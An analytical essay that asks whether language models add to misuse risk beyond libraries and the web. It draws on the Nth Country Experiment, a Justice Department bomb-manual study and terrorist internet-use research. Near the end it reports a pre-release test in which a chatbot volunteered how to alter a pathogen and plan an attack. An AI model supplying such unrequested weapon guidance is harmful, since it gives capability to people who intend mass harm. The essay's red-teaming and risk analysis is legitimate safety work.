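# Whether AI raises misuse risk beyond what libraries and textbooks already allow

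## The two arguments and the terms they use

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will use artificial intelligence to do deliberate harm, for instance by making a weapon or breaking into computer systems. Most of the debate concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, including scientific papers, books and online discussions, and anyone with a library card or an internet connection can read much of it. Developers also plan for the risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that every safety framework the leading AI companies had released by July 2025 referred to biological risk in some way.

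The basic dispute is whether a chatbot adds to misuse risk when it gives facts that are already in libraries. One side thinks it does, because a chatbot can find the facts, explain them at the reader's level and help when something goes wrong. The other side thinks it adds little, because a determined reader could always have found the facts, and because a lack of facts was never the main obstacle to misuse.

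### The uplift argument

People who worry about misuse speak of "uplift", meaning the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do without it. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Large-scale harm takes skill as well as intent, and most people lack the skill.
2. Few people have both, since those with the skill rarely want to do harm.
3. AI models supply skill cheaply to anybody who can use them.
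4. More people will therefore have both skill and intent, and an attack becomes more likely.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei worries that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has inside knowledge of the models and a commercial stake in them. He reasons that someone able to carry out a biological attack today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable temperament and a lot to lose. Skill and intent may even be negatively correlated, meaning that people with one are less likely to have the other.

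An example with invented figures shows how much that point matters. Suppose that in a population of a million, one person in 10,000 wants to do great harm and one in 1,000 has the skill to do it. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, or one person across ten such populations. If skilled people are less inclined to harm than others, the number is lower still. If a model gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to 100, even though nobody's wishes had changed. That thousandfold increase is an upper limit, because it assumes that the model provides all of the skill and that the hundred people lacked nothing else.

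Some evidence supports the claim that skilled people rarely want to do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) points out that universities in the United States award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But many terrorists are fairly well educated, as Amodei himself acknowledges. He answers that if attacks are hard enough that only skilled people succeed, the successful attackers will be skilled, whatever the relation between skill and intent in the wider population. The logic is sound, but it means the record of past attackers cannot confirm his view, because the same record would fit a world in which skill and intent were unrelated.

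In the third step, the model would do more than supply facts. Amodei compares it to technical support, since it would guide an average person through a process lasting weeks or months and help fix problems. He writes mainly about what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, though he thinks models were already approaching the relevant knowledge when he wrote. The step is therefore partly a claim about existing models and partly a forecast, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

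The objection that Amodei rates highest is separate from the one about libraries. It is that a model might be capable of helping violent people, but they may never use it that way. Such people are often erratic, and a months-long project may take more patience than most of them have. He grants that this could be true, and says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls it flimsy protection, because organised groups with an ideology do put in the time, and even a very rare motive could lead to an attack if it appears once. His case therefore depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood.

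### The library argument

*Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, states the sceptical case clearly. It reviews the evidence behind a policy paper on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and proposes two tests that any claim about misuse should pass.

The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that a model can supply information people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from textbooks, videos or the web. If people could get the information from another source with only a little inconvenience, the model does not contribute to the danger. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that lacking this information is a significant part of what stops people. 1a3orn gives the example of the atomic bomb, where the main obstacle is probably access to refined uranium, and controlling the uranium makes it unnecessary to censor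 physics textbooks. If lack of knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty, a model could remove only that 0.1%.

A claim has to pass both tests, and even then, the added risk has to be weighed against the benefits of open models. 1a3orn found that the policy paper's sources did not pass both. In the most frequently cited experiment, students asked chatbots questions, but no comparison group looked for the same information with a search engine, so the experiment could not show what the chatbots added. This finding covers only the models and studies available in 2023, but the two tests can be applied to any later study.

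Much of the disagreement depends on the word "easily". SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, had published one of the papers under review. Its researchers had already answered that they did not claim the information was unattainable elsewhere, but that models spare non-experts the work of finding and understanding it, and that ease affects behaviour. 1a3orn replied with a thought experiment in which nobody invented good internet search until 2020. Worried researchers could then have written the same sentences about Google, since it spares people a search through printed journals, and few readers would have concluded that governments should ban it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ease alone justifies a ban, but it leaves open whether ease changes what people do. Search engines may have raised the risk somewhat, and societies may have accepted the increase because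 the benefits were so large.

One of the SecureBio researchers took the point further in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, arguing that a textbook is the wrong comparison because a model also works as a cheap expert that explains, tutors and answers the beginner's actual question. On this view, a textbook can replace a model as a store of facts, but only another expert can replace it as an expert, and most people do not have ready access to one. A different commenter gave the harmless example of someone who wants a custom web application and can either spend hours learning to build one or ask ChatGPT to write it. The example slightly favors the worried side, though, because a web application consists of text that a model can produce in full. When a task involves handling physical materials, the reader still has to do that work after getting a good explanation.

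Other commenters pressed the blocker test. One, who had a degree in molecular biology, thought most of the barriers to a biological weapon were practical rather than theoretical. Another expected AI to help with weapons because it helps with nearly everything, but added that the same is true of paper and electric light. This commenter would be persuaded by evidence that AI is more useful for weapons than for other work. A third replied that the important comparison is between attack and defence.

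The blocker test is hard to settle from past attacks. Transformer quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who says that fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks are on record, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or something else is the barrier. The case for restrictions therefore depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. 1a3orn places it on those who want restrictions, while Amodei, who is concerned about possible deaths in the millions, is willing to act on weaker evidence.

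The two sides have also argued about different models. Several people who disagreed with the essay accepted that the chatbots of 2023 added little to what was already on the internet, but objected that the worry had always been about later models. 1a3orn replied that the essay criticised the state of the evidence, and that a case against banning future models would have looked different.

### The vocabulary, with bread as the example

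A novice is a person with little or no training in the field, but the word covers a wide range of people. Anthropic writes of people with basic backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while the students in the experiment that 1a3orn criticised only lacked graduate-level training in the sciences. An engineer who has never entered a biology laboratory and a theatre student would both count as novices in that experiment, though the same model may help them to very different degrees.

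If someone bakes a better loaf with a chatbot than without it, the improvement is called uplift. The term implies that AI helps, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer because some studies find that people do no better with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "treatment effect" instead, which allows for a positive, zero or negative result. It also points out that organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. The UK government's AI institute ties the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, researchers at the policy institute RAND apply it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. Only a comparison between people with and without AI is relevant to the library argument.

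The baseline is what the baker may use without the chatbot, such as a shelf of cookery books or the whole internet. A chatbot may seem far more useful than one old cookbook but little better than a thousand baking videos. Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline, reasoning that it is the most accessible alternative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, explains that search engines now build AI into their results, so a comparison group with "only the internet" may still receive some help from AI. "Baseline" can also mean a measurement of the same people before they get the tool. If the baker's loaves improve after that measurement, practice might be the cause, which is why a separate comparison group matters.

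A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and others can follow from the page. Knowing by touch when the dough is ready is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from colleagues. Anthropic's account uses "tacit knowledge" for two different things. Some know-how, such as recognizing a subtle visual cue, is difficult to put into words. Other know-how would be easy to put into words, but nobody has written it into the instructions. A baker's habit of adding less water on humid days is of the second kind, and a model trained on enough conversations between bakers might well pass it on.

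Suppose that 100 people try to bake a loaf of bread, but only ten have an oven, and half of those ten succeed with the usual recipe, making five loaves. A much better recipe would let all ten succeed, doubling the number of loaves to ten, while giving everyone an oven and the old recipe would produce fifty. Getting an oven is the binding step, a step whose difficulty stops most attempts, so that making it easier changes the outcome. Both sides of the misuse debate could describe the effect of the better recipe accurately, one by saying that it doubled the number of successes and the other by saying that 90 of the 100 people still have no bread. Which description matters more depends on how much harm one extra success would do, and an extra loaf of bread does none.

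Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what existing resources already make possible. For example, suppose an eleventh ladder shop opens in a town that has ten. Some people who fall off ladders are badly hurt, but the new shop adds only the falls that would not have happened with a ladder from one of the others. The library argument is that the marginal risk of AI is small, which can be true even if the harm itself would be grave.

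### Three questions in one

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether AI gives better answers than the alternatives, whether better answers help people complete tasks they would otherwise have failed, and whether people who intend harm cause more of it when they can complete more of those tasks.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether a model answers well by giving it an exam, with no human user involved. But as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns, a high score does not imply that people who use the model will do better at real tasks. The baker can ask the wrong question, misread perfect advice, or burn the loaf. To learn what people can do with a model's help, researchers have to watch them work with and without it. The choice of task also matters, because writing a plan is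 different from carrying it out in a laboratory.

Whether better performance leads to more harm depends on factors that most experiments leave out, such as how many people want to do harm, whether they persist, whether they can get materials and whether somebody stops them. Transformer reported that when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

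The two arguments conflict at different points in this chain. The uplift argument holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The substitution test challenges the claim that a model's answers are better than what people could easily find elsewhere. The blocker test assumes for the sake of argument that the answers are better, and checks whether a lack of answers was what held people back. Amodei's favourite objection applies later still, and is that even if a model could make unskilled people capable, the dangerous ones among them probably wouldn't finish the work.

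## What libraries, textbooks and the web already provide

The substitution test requires an account of what people can already learn without a model. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives one for biology, based on the AI tools of autumn 2023. It concludes that both scientific novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI.

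This conclusion rests on ordinary sources. American teenagers learn the principles of genetics and genetic engineering in Advanced Placement Biology, with some practical work in class, and 237,338 of them took the exam in 2022. More than 75,000 people have entered iGEM, an international competition in which high school and university teams design and build biological systems. Certificates and two-year degrees teach workers who make medicines to run laboratory equipment and grow living cells. Free exam help in plain language is also in demand, and one animated video about mutations has over two million views. Trained scientists can also use research papers, which describe methods in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the work. Batalis thought a chatbot might save an expert time but would not change what the expert could do.

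Without a chatbot, a novice has to find the information, choose between sources and combine them into a plan, while still learning the vocabulary. Batalis did not claim that this was quick. Carrying out the plan in a laboratory is a separate difficulty, and several of the sources do not teach laboratory work. In 2023 it was unclear how much a chatbot improved on a search engine, or whether its unchecked answers were accurate enough to be dangerous.

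The conclusion is therefore about what is possible, and leaves open how much a new tool matters. A tool can let many more people do something that was already possible, as airlines did for crossing the Atlantic.

### The review of the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with having internet access alone. Some of the thirteen authors work at Cohere and Mistral, which build language models, so the sceptical side has commercial interests too.

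The conclusion about information rests on four studies. One was the student exercise that 1a3orn criticised for lacking a comparison group. Two others compared people using a model with people using only the internet and found no statistically significant difference. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give enough detail to show whether the result was significant. A non-significant result can mean that the model did not help or that the study was too small to detect the help it gave. So nobody had yet shown a meaningful increase in risk, but the evidence did not rule one out.

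Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early part of the "biorisk chain", which runs from harmful intent to the release of a biological agent. An attacker would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no study that had measured whether better information leads to more success at the later stages, so the argument was plausible but untested.

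The studies in the review tested models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Peppin and colleagues added a passage on newer systems to the final version, published at a conference in June 2025. OpenAI had reported that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology tests. Peppin and colleagues kept their main conclusion, but they described biological harm from AI as a future risk and said that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility. Both versions predate the models of 2026, so neither can settle what those models add.

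Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that much, if not all, of the relevant information was already open to anyone with "above average search capabilities", a condition that excludes about half of all people. They also quoted OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which listed the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" as a key risk. OpenAI and its critics therefore agreed that the information was public but disagreed about how much the difficulty of finding it mattered.

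Lentzos and colleagues argued that the skill to handle dangerous organisms is a bigger barrier than getting hold of them. Living organisms change and respond to how people handle them, so anyone trying to make a weapon from them faces a long process of trial and error. If the work were simple, they reasoned, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded at it.

### Three physicists and a library

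In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Officials were worried about which countries would get the bomb next, and analysts called this the "Nth country" problem because nobody knew how many there would be. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the documents on the experiment that the US government has released.

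David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory. They could read the open literature and get unclassified technical help, including computer calculations, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced weapons designer might have revealed with a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

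The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden finished with a design on paper that was detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. After their final briefing at Livermore, the weapons designer James Frank told them the bomb would have worked, with a force of roughly the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

This strongly supports the claim that dangerous knowledge can be assembled from public sources, as it was here decades before the web. It also supports 1a3orn's point about the atomic bomb. The designers' report estimated that plants to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Employing two or three physicists for a few years cost little by comparison. According to the National Security Archive, access to nuclear material is still the most significant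 barrier. *Weekly Document 8: Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, adds that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with making the material and parts and assembling them without getting killed.

But the experiment is weak evidence about what novices could do. Frank suggested, when asked, that not just any three physicists could have done the same. The laboratory was strict in choosing its staff and even stricter with postdoctoral researchers, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They already understood the vocabulary and knew which equations applied. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists of the Second World War. They still needed three years, so a novice with the same books might never have finished.

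When the Department of Energy released the project's reports, it removed the bibliography, even though anyone could read the publications listed. The department seems to have thought that a list of the right sources was itself worth protecting. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the other cuts, but found it hard to fault the view that weapon design information deserves special protection. The removal of the bibliography is awkward for the library argument, because a reader in a library may lack a good reading list.

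The designers also had no way to confirm their work until Frank gave his verdict. Their years of training made them confident in it without a test. Someone without that training could copy the same design and not know whether to trust it.

### The Justice Department's study of bomb manuals

The library argument is harder to make for home-made bombs than for nuclear weapons, because the ingredients for home-made bombs are far more common. After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online within hours. Congress later ordered a study of how easily people could find such instructions and whether terrorists used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) did the study with a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms.

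The committee easily found the material. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely about making bombs or similar weapons, all open to any visitor. The FBI's explosives unit had collected about 48 underground publications, which were easy to buy. One committee member found more than 110 texts on a single website. Books written for engineers, farmers and soldiers contained equally useful information. One bombing suspect admitted copying a device from a magazine article about a murder case.

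The evidence that offenders used the material was weaker. Investigators often found manuals in bombers' homes. The department considered this strong circumstantial evidence, but acknowledged that in some cases it had no hard proof that the owner had followed them. The link was clearer in other cases, such as a group of plotters who worked from a manual and another whose members learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet. The FBI arrested both groups before they could attack. Between 1985 and June 1996, ATF investigators working on at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet.

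Those 34 cases show that some people who built bombs had read about how to make them. To tell whether the instructions made a difference, one would also need to know how many of these people would have managed without them, or with a printed book. FBI figures showed that bombings in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but nobody had compared the rise with the spread of instructions, and the department said it had "no empirical data" on what share of the rise, if any, was due to them. Most households had no web access during that decade, so the web is unlikely to explain much of the rise, though printed manuals might have contributed.

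The study also reports that the department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, and that about half came with sketches, descriptions or other details taken from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had built a working nuclear device from published information. People could find instructions for both kinds of weapon, but they built only the conventional bombs. The blocker test predicts this difference, because nuclear material was the binding step only for nuclear devices. A finding about one weapon therefore may not apply to another.

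The FBI and ATF expected published bomb-making instructions to keep playing a significant role in future attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that Congress eventually made it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or to teach a particular person known to be planning one. The law did not ban sharing the information without that intent or knowledge.

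### Whether the web made attackers more capable

The web made instructions much easier to get. People who once needed a specialist catalogue or a large library could now find the same text at home. If easier access to instructions produces more capable attackers, the effect might be visible in the history of terrorism since the 1990s.

Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, found a vast amount of training material on jihadist websites but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train followers online. She described the web as a "resource bank" that sympathisers mostly ran and used themselves, rather than a virtual training camp. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, disputed the common belief that the internet was a reliable source of operational knowledge for terrorists. He made a distinction similar to that between explicit and tacit knowledge, and doubted that websites could replace training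 camps and practice.

*'Bomb-making for beginners'* (Stenersen, 2013), a later study of online bomb-making courses, found that the courses attracted wide interest but few active participants. The interest suggests that some sympathisers wanted more than the existing manuals offered. The low participation fits the objection about patience that Amodei took seriously.

COJIT's *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* describes a decade in which jihadist training material also became better at teaching, which made self-study easier, especially for people acting alone. Interactive lessons became less common on open platforms, though they may have moved to encrypted apps, where researchers know much less about them. A collection of documents can therefore become more useful when someone explains the same information better.

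In a 2014 study of 119 terrorists who acted alone, Gill, Horgan and Deckert found that 46% had learned some part of their method from online sources. The share was 65% among those inspired by al-Qaeda and 37% among those on the extreme right. In 2015, Gill and Corner compared lone attackers who used the internet to learn or to contact others with those who did not. They found that internet use was growing, but concluded that it had changed how such people learned without increasing their number. They saw the internet as a substitute for other ways of communicating, and not necessarily as something that made attackers more powerful.

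That is the best historical evidence for the library argument, because it suggests that attackers mostly swapped one source for another when instructions became easier to get. But a count of attackers is a limited measure of capability. Attacks could become more sophisticated while the number of attackers stayed the same. The number could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as better policing, which would hide an increase caused by the internet.

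In a later, larger study, *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues examined 223 people who had been convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom or had died while carrying out an attack there. The cases ran from 1990 to 2014 and covered jihadists and the extreme right. Learning online was more common among people who had planned attacks than among those who had only given material support. It was also more common among those who had used home-made bombs or firearms, or had killed someone, and less common among those who had carried out unarmed assaults. The researchers concluded that the internet makes planning easier but is not necessary for it.

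This pattern could mean that online instructions made people more dangerous. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that people who had already decided to build a bomb looked up how to do it, while people who meant to punch someone had nothing to look up. Gill and colleagues prefer to see the offender as leading and the internet as something he draws on, but they often could not establish the order of events, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They also worked mainly from news reports and other public records, and if those sources did not mention that someone had learned online, they recorded that he had not, so the true share who did may be higher.

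In the earlier research, lone attackers in the United States were less likely to learn online than those elsewhere. Gill and Corner suggested that this might be because Americans can get guns more easily. Someone with a gun needs instructions less than someone who has to build a weapon, so instructions could matter more in countries where guns are hard to get.

*The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, a more recent study of 231 terrorists, found that they used the internet heavily, both to make contacts and to learn about planned activities. But it found little reason to think that online contact was replacing contact in person, and most of the terrorists operated both online and offline. They may have sought out other people because the web lacked something they needed. They may also have wanted company or approval, in which case the in-person contact would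 not be evidence about whether the instructions on the web were adequate.

The main weakness of these counts is that the databases include only people who were caught, convicted or killed. They leave out anyone who wanted to attack but gave up after reading a few confusing pages. Those people are the most likely to be affected by a clearer or more accessible source, and data about successful or nearly successful attackers cannot show how many of them there were.

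### From "available" to "no added risk"

A better source can add risk even when the information is already public. To use a public fact, a person has to find it, understand it and know whether to trust it. The blocker test applies to these steps too, so a tool that makes them easier can add risk only if those steps used to stop people.

Public technical information has often been slow or dangerous to use. The young physicists at Livermore spent years on public material that they were unusually well prepared to understand. The Justice Department quoted an online forum user who said he nearly blew his arms off while following a recipe for an explosive. It also described two boys, aged 11 and 14, who burned themselves badly while following instructions from the internet. They had found the information without much trouble but weren't competent to use it. A clearer explanation might have kept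 them safe or stopped them from trying, but it could also help somebody who meant to hurt others.

It is harder to show that these obstacles stopped people who would otherwise have done harm. Suppose 1,000 people set out to build a dangerous device. Four hundred give up because they cannot find instructions they understand, and 1% of the other 600 complete all the later stages, so six people succeed. If everyone had clear instructions and the 400 were as capable and determined as the rest, four of them would also succeed, bringing the total to ten. But if those 400 would have given up on the practical work anyway, the total would stay at six.

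The figures are invented, but the example shows why the two sides can accept the same facts about libraries and disagree about the risk. People who think early and late obstacles stop mostly the same people will expect little change from better instructions, while those who think the obstacles stop different people, such as a patient and practical person who never learned to read scientific papers, will expect more. The studies of convicted terrorists cannot show which view is right, because they do not follow the people who dropped out.

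The example also fixes the number of people who try at 1,000, but that number could change. Batalis points out that a belief that chatbots have made biological weapons easy might attract some people who had assumed such weapons were beyond them. Most would presumably run into the same practical obstacles as everyone before them, but the number of attempts could rise even if chatbots were no better than libraries.

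## What a language model does that a library does not

People trying to learn something from books can give up at several points, and a chatbot helps more at some of them than at others. As a harmless example, suppose Nora, who has never repaired an engine, has just inherited a small boat with a fifty-year-old outboard motor that starts easily, runs for a few minutes and then dies. She can use a public library with a good selection of repair manuals, or ask a chatbot.

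### Seven stages of a boat repair

Nora's first difficulty is knowing what to ask. Most repair manuals have a chapter for each part of the engine, which helps a reader who already suspects a part, but Nora knows only the symptom. She might spend an evening on the ignition chapter when the cause is a closed air vent on the fuel tank, which slowly starves the motor of fuel. If she describes the symptom to a chatbot in her own words, the first answer will probably mention the vent.

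Next she has to find sources. The manufacturer stopped printing the manual for her motor decades ago, and the library may need a week to borrow a copy. A chatbot answers in seconds, but if its training data did not include that manual, it may give her the figures for a similar motor without mentioning the difference.

Nora then has to choose which sources to trust. In a library, a publisher and a librarian have already done some of this by judging each book worth having, but she still has to decide whether a manual for a later version of the motor will do. A chatbot makes the choice for her, often without showing how. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* that ordinary search results let people see who published a page and whether other pages disagree, while a chatbot's answer gives fewer of these clues.

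Sources can also contradict each other. Nora's motor burns a mixture of petrol and oil. The ratio in the old manual is one part oil to 25 parts petrol, but the ratio on the label of a new bottle of oil is one to 50. With only the two texts, she has to work out why they differ. A chatbot can explain that the ratio on the label is for a newer type of motor, but it can also wrongly give her the newer figure, which is probably more common online.

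The model's advantage is clearest with jargon. A manual may say to clean the float bowl without explaining what that is, while a chatbot can explain it as many times as the reader likes. But knowing the words does not always get a reader much further. A reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in a scientific database and got lost in the results. Claude could have explained the terms, but the reporter thought that doing anything with them would still take an exhausting amount of effort.

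Manuals are also written for a properly equipped workshop. If Nora tells a chatbot which tools she owns, it can adapt the instructions to them, but sometimes the right advice is to stop. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data, using reference answers written by experienced technicians. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but sometimes described technician-level phone repairs without making clear where an amateur should stop.

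The last stage is working out what went wrong when a repair fails. Suppose Nora opens the vent and the motor still dies. The manual lists the same causes in the same order as before, but a chatbot can adjust its suggestions to what she has already tried. Relying on the library is most expensive at this stage, because the usual alternative is to pay a mechanic.

Rahman and colleagues found serious weaknesses at this stage. All six models made substantial errors in diagnosing faults on circuit boards and in deciding what to do first. GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended risky disk-repair software before telling the owner to copy the drive. The study tested only first answers, without photographs or follow-up questions, so the models might have corrected some of these errors in a longer conversation. A smaller model from the GPT-5.4 family scored the answers, so GPT-5.4's lead is less certain than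 the pattern of mistakes, which the researchers examined by hand.

### What a usable answer costs

The model usually saves Nora time, but it can also add to the risk that she acts on a mistake. A simple formula puts the two on the same scale:

Expected cost = search + understanding + checking + (chance of error × cost of an error)

The chance of error here is the chance that the user acts on a wrong answer after whatever checking she does, so it depends on the user as well as the source. The figures below are invented, and all losses are in hours of Nora's time.

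| Question and source | Search | Understanding | Checking | Chance × cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the motor die? Library | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 10% × 2 = 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Why does the motor die? Model | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30% × 2 = 0.6 | 1.6 |
| How much oil does it need? Library | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 5.5 |
| How much oil does it need? Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15% × 100 = 15 | 15.5 |

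The model is much better than the library for the first question, even though it misleads Nora three times as often. She loses two hours on a wrong guess, and she finds out as soon as the motor dies again. The library is better for the second question, because a motor with too little oil can run normally until it is ruined, so she gets no warning that the answer was wrong. The model would match the library there only if the chance of an unnoticed error fell to 5%.

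A mechanic who asked the same model the same question would probably notice an odd ratio. If that cut the chance of error to 1%, the total would be 1.5 hours. Nora could get some of the same protection by asking the model and then spending an hour and a half confirming the figure in the manual. That would lower her chance of error to the library's 2% and bring her total to 3.8 hours, which is less than with either source alone.

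Spatharioti and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment. They randomly assigned 90 people to compare pairs of cars using either a search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. People took about 3.4 minutes per comparison with the search engine and 1.6 with the model, and the two groups were about equally accurate on routine comparisons. The last comparison involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, and 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, against 47% of the model group. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

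GPT-3.5 is now very old, so those error rates are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting finding is that people did not notice the errors. In a second experiment the researchers coloured the doubtful figures in the model's answers. People were willing to check the marked figures, and accuracy on the hard comparison rose from 26% to more than 50%.

Without such a prompt, people check chatbot answers inconsistently. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up elsewhere, yet some never questioned the chatbot and others checked everything. Whether they checked depended mainly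 on existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. However, each question paid only ten pence, and someone who could lose an engine has more reason to be careful.

The formula also leaves out what people learn while searching. In *Althea* (2026), a study of fact-checking tools, people who searched for themselves were later better at judging unfamiliar claims than people who used either of two chatbot versions. Only 46% of those who searched for themselves came back for the later session, compared with more than 70% of the chatbot users, so the difference may partly reflect who returned. If the effect is real, an evening spent reading the manuals would prepare Nora better for the next breakdown than asking a chatbot would.

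Applied to misuse, the formula suggests that a model helps skilled people more reliably than novices. Mistakes with dangerous materials can do serious harm, and novices are the least able to spot them. But some people can succeed even when the average cost is high. In the oil example, 85% of owners in Nora's position would get the right answer in half an hour. Nora's expected cost is what matters to her, but the risk to society depends on how many people succeed, because one person's failed attempt does not cancel another's success.

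Wrong answers are more likely to ruin a long project. If a project needed ten answers, each with an independent 85% chance of being right, and the user never caught a mistake, about 20% of attempts would get all ten right.

### What conversation adds

Most people ask a chatbot a series of questions, and Sandbrink (2023) built much of his case on this in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He argued that models, unlike search engines, can combine knowledge from many sources, adapt it to non-experts and point out things the user did not know to ask about. He also expected them to become effective laboratory assistants that give tailored instructions and help when an experiment fails. But he left open whether the models of 2023 taught users more effectively than a search engine, and he called many of the risks speculative.

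Nora's repair shows how a conversation differs from a very good book. She can say which word in an answer confused her. She can photograph her own carburettor and ask which screw the instructions mean, whereas the drawing in the manual may show a slightly different part. After each test, she can report the result and ask what it rules out. But if the model misidentifies the part in her photograph, its later advice will be about the wrong part.

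Sandbrink expected made-up answers to disappear as developers improved their models. Three years later, models still made many mistakes on the repair questions, though some were omissions or bad priorities rather than made-up answers.

One of Sandbrink's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and also tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, missed a basic point about a type of organism outside his specialty. Sandbrink found in June 2023 that ChatGPT readily explained what the scientist had missed. A microbiology textbook would presumably have explained it too, so the scientist's main problem may have been that he didn't know what to ask. The example is suggestive, but Sandbrink already knew where the cult had gone wrong when he tested ChatGPT, and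 he acknowledges that the cult failed for other reasons as well.

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes a chatbot that volunteered information its tester had not asked for. An AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test the chatbot before its release. Relman said the chatbot described how to alter a known pathogen and plan an attack with it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

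Relman has advised the US government on biological threats, so a novice would be unlikely to think of points that had not occurred to him. But his account is hard for outsiders to assess because a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, and he asked the newspaper to leave out details that might inspire an attack. An expert can also tell a sound suggestion from a foolish one, which a novice often cannot. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read other chatbot transcripts for the Times, thought their logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

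Books also raise points that readers hadn't thought to ask about. Nora's manual probably warns her never to run the motor out of the water. But its author had to choose warnings that would suit every reader, while a chatbot can choose one that fits what Nora has just said she is about to do.

When The Times asked about more than a dozen chatbot conversations it had collected from experts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not give enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google also said its biologists had found that one expert's chats with an earlier Gemini model contained publicly available information and were not harmful. In a separate case, Indian police accused a doctor of plotting a poison attack, and an investigator said the doctor had consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, the doctor had looked for information already accessible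 online. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic argued that "plausible-sounding text" is very different from what someone would need to act. None of these replies settles Relman's case, because he did not say which company's chatbot he had tested.

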